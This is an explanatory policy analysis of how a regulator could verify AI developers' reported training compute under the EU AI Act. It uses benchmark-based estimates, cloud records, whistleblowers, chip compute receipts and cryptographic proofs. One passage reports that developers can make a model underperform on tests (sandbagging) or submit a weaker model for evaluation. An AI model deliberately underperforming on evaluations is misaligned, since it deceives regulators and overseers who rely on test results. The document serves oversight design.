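### A hundred reports

Erben and colleagues also propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The regulator would estimate each model's compute from its scores, as Epoch AI does when it imputes compute, and compare the estimate with the developer's figure. They suggest using this comparison for spot checks on models whose reported compute is well below the threshold.

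An invented example shows how often such a check would be right. Suppose that:

1. A regulator receives 100 reports. In 97 of them the compute figure is true, and in the other three the developer has reported a tenth of what it used.
2. The errors in the regulator's estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. An error of one standard deviation is a factor of 10^0.4, or 2.5.
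3. The regulator flags a report if the estimate is more than two standard deviations above the reported figure. This is 0.8 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 6.3.

On a bell curve, 2.3% of cases are more than two standard deviations above the average. The regulator would therefore flag about two of the 97 honest reports.

If a developer divides its true compute by *k*, the gap between the estimate and the report grows by log₁₀ *k*. The chance of a flag is:

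chance of a flag = Φ(log₁₀ *k* ÷ 0.4 − 2)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than *z* standard deviations above the mean. For a tenfold understatement, log₁₀ 10 ÷ 0.4 is 2.5, and the chance of catching a false report is Φ(0.5), or 69%. The regulator would therefore catch about two of the three false reports. Of the four reports it flagged, about two would be false and two honest.

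| Understatement | Chance of a flag | False reports caught out of three | Share of all flags that are false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ reported as 9 × 10²⁴ (2.2 times) | 13% | 0.4 | 15% |
| 3 times | 21% | 0.6 | 22% |
| 10 times | 69% | 2.1 | 48% |
| 30 times | 95% | 2.9 | 56% |

The case in the top row matters most for the EU's threshold. A developer that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could avoid the systemic-risk duties by reporting 9 × 10²⁴, and the regulator would miss this about seven times out of eight.

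Checking only whether the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP wouldn't solve this. The estimate would be above that threshold 77% of the time for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but also 45% of the time for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP whose developer reported its compute honestly.

A lower cut-off would catch more understatements but also flag more honest developers. If the regulator flagged everything more than one standard deviation above the reported figure, it would catch 93% of the tenfold understatements and flag about 15 honest developers. At three standard deviations, it would hardly ever flag an honest developer but would catch only 31% of the tenfold understatements.

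### How the assumptions affect the result

The standard deviation of 0.4 implies that 90% of estimates are within a factor of 4.5 of the truth. This is close to the factor of 5.0 that Epoch AI found when it tested imputed compute on models with known totals. The spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found on a single test implies a standard deviation of about 0.63, which would raise the two-standard-deviation cut-off to a factor of 18. The regulator would then catch only 34% of the tenfold understatements.

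The assumption that errors average zero holds only if the curve is up to date. Suppose the compute needed for a given score falls to a third in a year, and the regulator uses a year-old curve. Its estimates for honest developers would be three times too high on average, and it would flag about 20 of the 97 instead of two. Real efficiency may also have more extreme cases than a bell curve predicts, which would add false alarms.

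Nobody knows what share of reports are false, so the three in the example are a guess. About a quarter of the flags would be correct if only one report in 100 contained a tenfold understatement, and about three-quarters would be if ten did.

The result also depends on which developers misreport. If most of them use inefficient methods, which leave more room to understate compute, the regulator would catch fewer than the table suggests.

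### Why adding benchmarks helps only a little

Averaging the estimates from many benchmarks could reduce the error. If ten benchmarks each gave an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.4, and their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.13.

But most of the important causes of error affect many tests at once. Better training data, a strong teacher model or more efficient methods will raise a model's scores on most tests. Ruan and colleagues found that a single general ability explains most of the variation in models' scores, so the errors are probably correlated across tests too.

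If the correlation between any two tests' errors is ρ, the standard deviation of an average over *n* tests is:

standard deviation = 0.4 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If we assume, for illustration, a correlation of 0.8, ten tests reduce the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.36. No number of tests could reduce it below 0.4 × √0.8, which is also about 0.36. The table shows the chance of a flag, with the cut-off at two standard deviations in each case.

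| Understatement | One test | Ten tests, correlated errors | Ten tests, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 13% | 15% | 77% |
| 3 times | 21% | 25% | 96% |
| 10 times | 69% | 78% | almost 100% |

A regulator that assumed the tests' errors were independent would also set its cut-off far too low. It would calculate two standard deviations as a factor of 1.8 and flag about 24% of honest developers. Epoch AI's typical errors already come from combining several tests, so a regulator that starts from those errors can expect even less improvement from adding more tests.

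Tests are more useful together when they fail for different reasons. For instance, training a model on competition mathematics doesn't by itself raise an estimate of the model's size based on its knowledge of obscure facts.

### What to do after a flag

Half of the flags in the main example are false alarms, so a flag justifies questions but not a fine. The Commission can ask for the chip-hours, the number of tokens, any teacher models and any older models the developer reused. An honest developer with good records should be able to answer quickly, so a false alarm need not take much of either side's time.

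If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq explains. It can also regulate the model without proving that the compute figure is false. Erben and colleagues point out that Article 51 lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute was below the threshold.

The check is more useful to a regulator than its error rate suggests. Suppose a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁶. The developer may have lied, or it may have found a much better method. In either case, the high scores are evidence that the model could be capable enough to warrant the extra regulatory duties.

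A fine for false information, by contrast, requires evidence about what the developer did. For this purpose the scores are only a lead.

### Developers that expect the check

The calculation assumes that a dishonest developer does nothing to avoid being flagged, but such a developer can make its false figures agree with each other.

A developer can also present a weaker model than the one it trained. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can make a model underperform on tests (known as sandbagging), and that a regulator may test a different model from the one customers use. The measured scores would then be normal for the reported compute.

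A regulator can make it harder for a developer to hide a model's ability by testing the version on sale, without warning and with new questions. A developer usually wants customers to see how good its model is, so hiding the model's ability from everyone would defeat much of the purpose of training it. This incentive doesn't apply to models a developer keeps for its own use.

### Evidence from outside the developer's reports

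To catch a careful liar, a regulator needs evidence that the developer can't easily alter. Many proposals for such evidence involve the chips and data centres. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 of them on a scale from usable now to speculative. He found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical way to verify them.

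The main kinds of evidence differ in what they could confirm and how soon a regulator could use them:

| Evidence | What it could confirm | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | Misses chips the developer owns and runs split between companies | Data exist now; legal access is uncertain |
| Whistleblowers | Whether internal figures match the report | Depends on someone coming forward with proof | The EU already has a secure channel |
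| Compute receipts from chips | How many operations the chips performed | Must resist tampering and be linked to a particular model | Years of development |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole training run | That a stated procedure and dataset produced the model | Far too slow for large models | Small demonstrations |
| Cryptographic proof of a test result | How well a fixed model does on newly chosen text | Gives no compute total | Prototype |

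### Cloud records

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now. A regulator could use them to catch a developer that reported half its actual training tokens and half the actual length of its run, since the bill would still show the full number of days.

The records give only an upper limit on a training run's compute, because a customer may also use the chips for experiments or to answer users' questions. Software can help separate these uses. In one set of experiments, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. But researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

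Cloud records are also least useful for some of the largest developers. If the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, the records aren't independent. A developer could also split a training run across several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

Legal access to data is another obstacle for the EU. Erben and colleagues say that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. An honest developer would have a good reason to take part, and a refusal would at least give regulators a reason to ask questions.

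### Whistleblowers

An employee may know the true token count, or may have seen colleagues change a figure before reporting it. The employee could reveal a twofold understatement that no benchmark would detect.

The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting channel for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models, such as engineers and contractors. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that people who use the channel can follow their report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are. The AI Office's general complaints form is less suitable because it requires complainants to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

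The anonymous account of Huawei's Pangu models came without internal records. A regulator that received the same account could follow up by using its details to request particular checkpoints, logs or source files from the company.

### Compute receipts

A compute receipt would be a signed record that a chip produces of how many operations it has performed. The regulator could add up the receipts for a training run instead of trusting the developer's total.

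Part of the technology already exists in Nvidia's H100, which Ansari reports has counters for its operations. Nvidia meant these counters for finding faults. The operator can access them through the chip's built-in software, so they would be weak evidence against someone determined to cheat.

More secure designs would add dedicated circuits. One proposal spreads 10,000 small blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Finding space for them is easier than stopping an owner with physical possession of the chip from tampering with it.

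Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such a system, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread. A regulator would therefore have to wait about 5.5 to 8 years from the start of development. He argues that the chips don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces an inspector can find, which is similar to the standard nuclear inspectors use.

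Even with a reliable receipt for the operations performed, the regulator would have to link those operations to a model. A developer might assign some of the chip time for a large run to other projects. Checkpoints and cloud records could help show which chips trained which model.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a stated training procedure and dataset produced its model, while keeping the weights and data secret.

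In practice, proving a training run takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps, based on the figures DeepSeek published. Proving them at 15 minutes each would take 6.7 years, and each step involved vastly more arithmetic than a VGG-11 step.

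Liang and colleagues' method avoids this problem by having the developer prove only how well the finished model performs. The developer first commits to the model's weights by publishing a kind of digital fingerprint, which prevents it from changing them later. The regulator then chooses new text, and the developer calculates the model's loss on it and proves that the committed weights gave that result.

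For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations on a 512-token passage took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, so the proof contains no information about training compute. A developer could train a model on 10 trillion tokens, report 1 trillion, and still pass with a valid proof of the model's loss.

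The method could still improve a plausibility check on a closed model by giving the regulator a trustworthy loss on text the developer couldn't have prepared for, without the regulator seeing the weights. Other systems can prove that a particular answer came from a committed model. If a regulator could use both kinds of proof on the version customers use, the developer would find it much harder to submit a weaker model for testing. The regulator would still have to estimate compute from the loss, with the same uncertainty about how efficiently the developer had trained the model.
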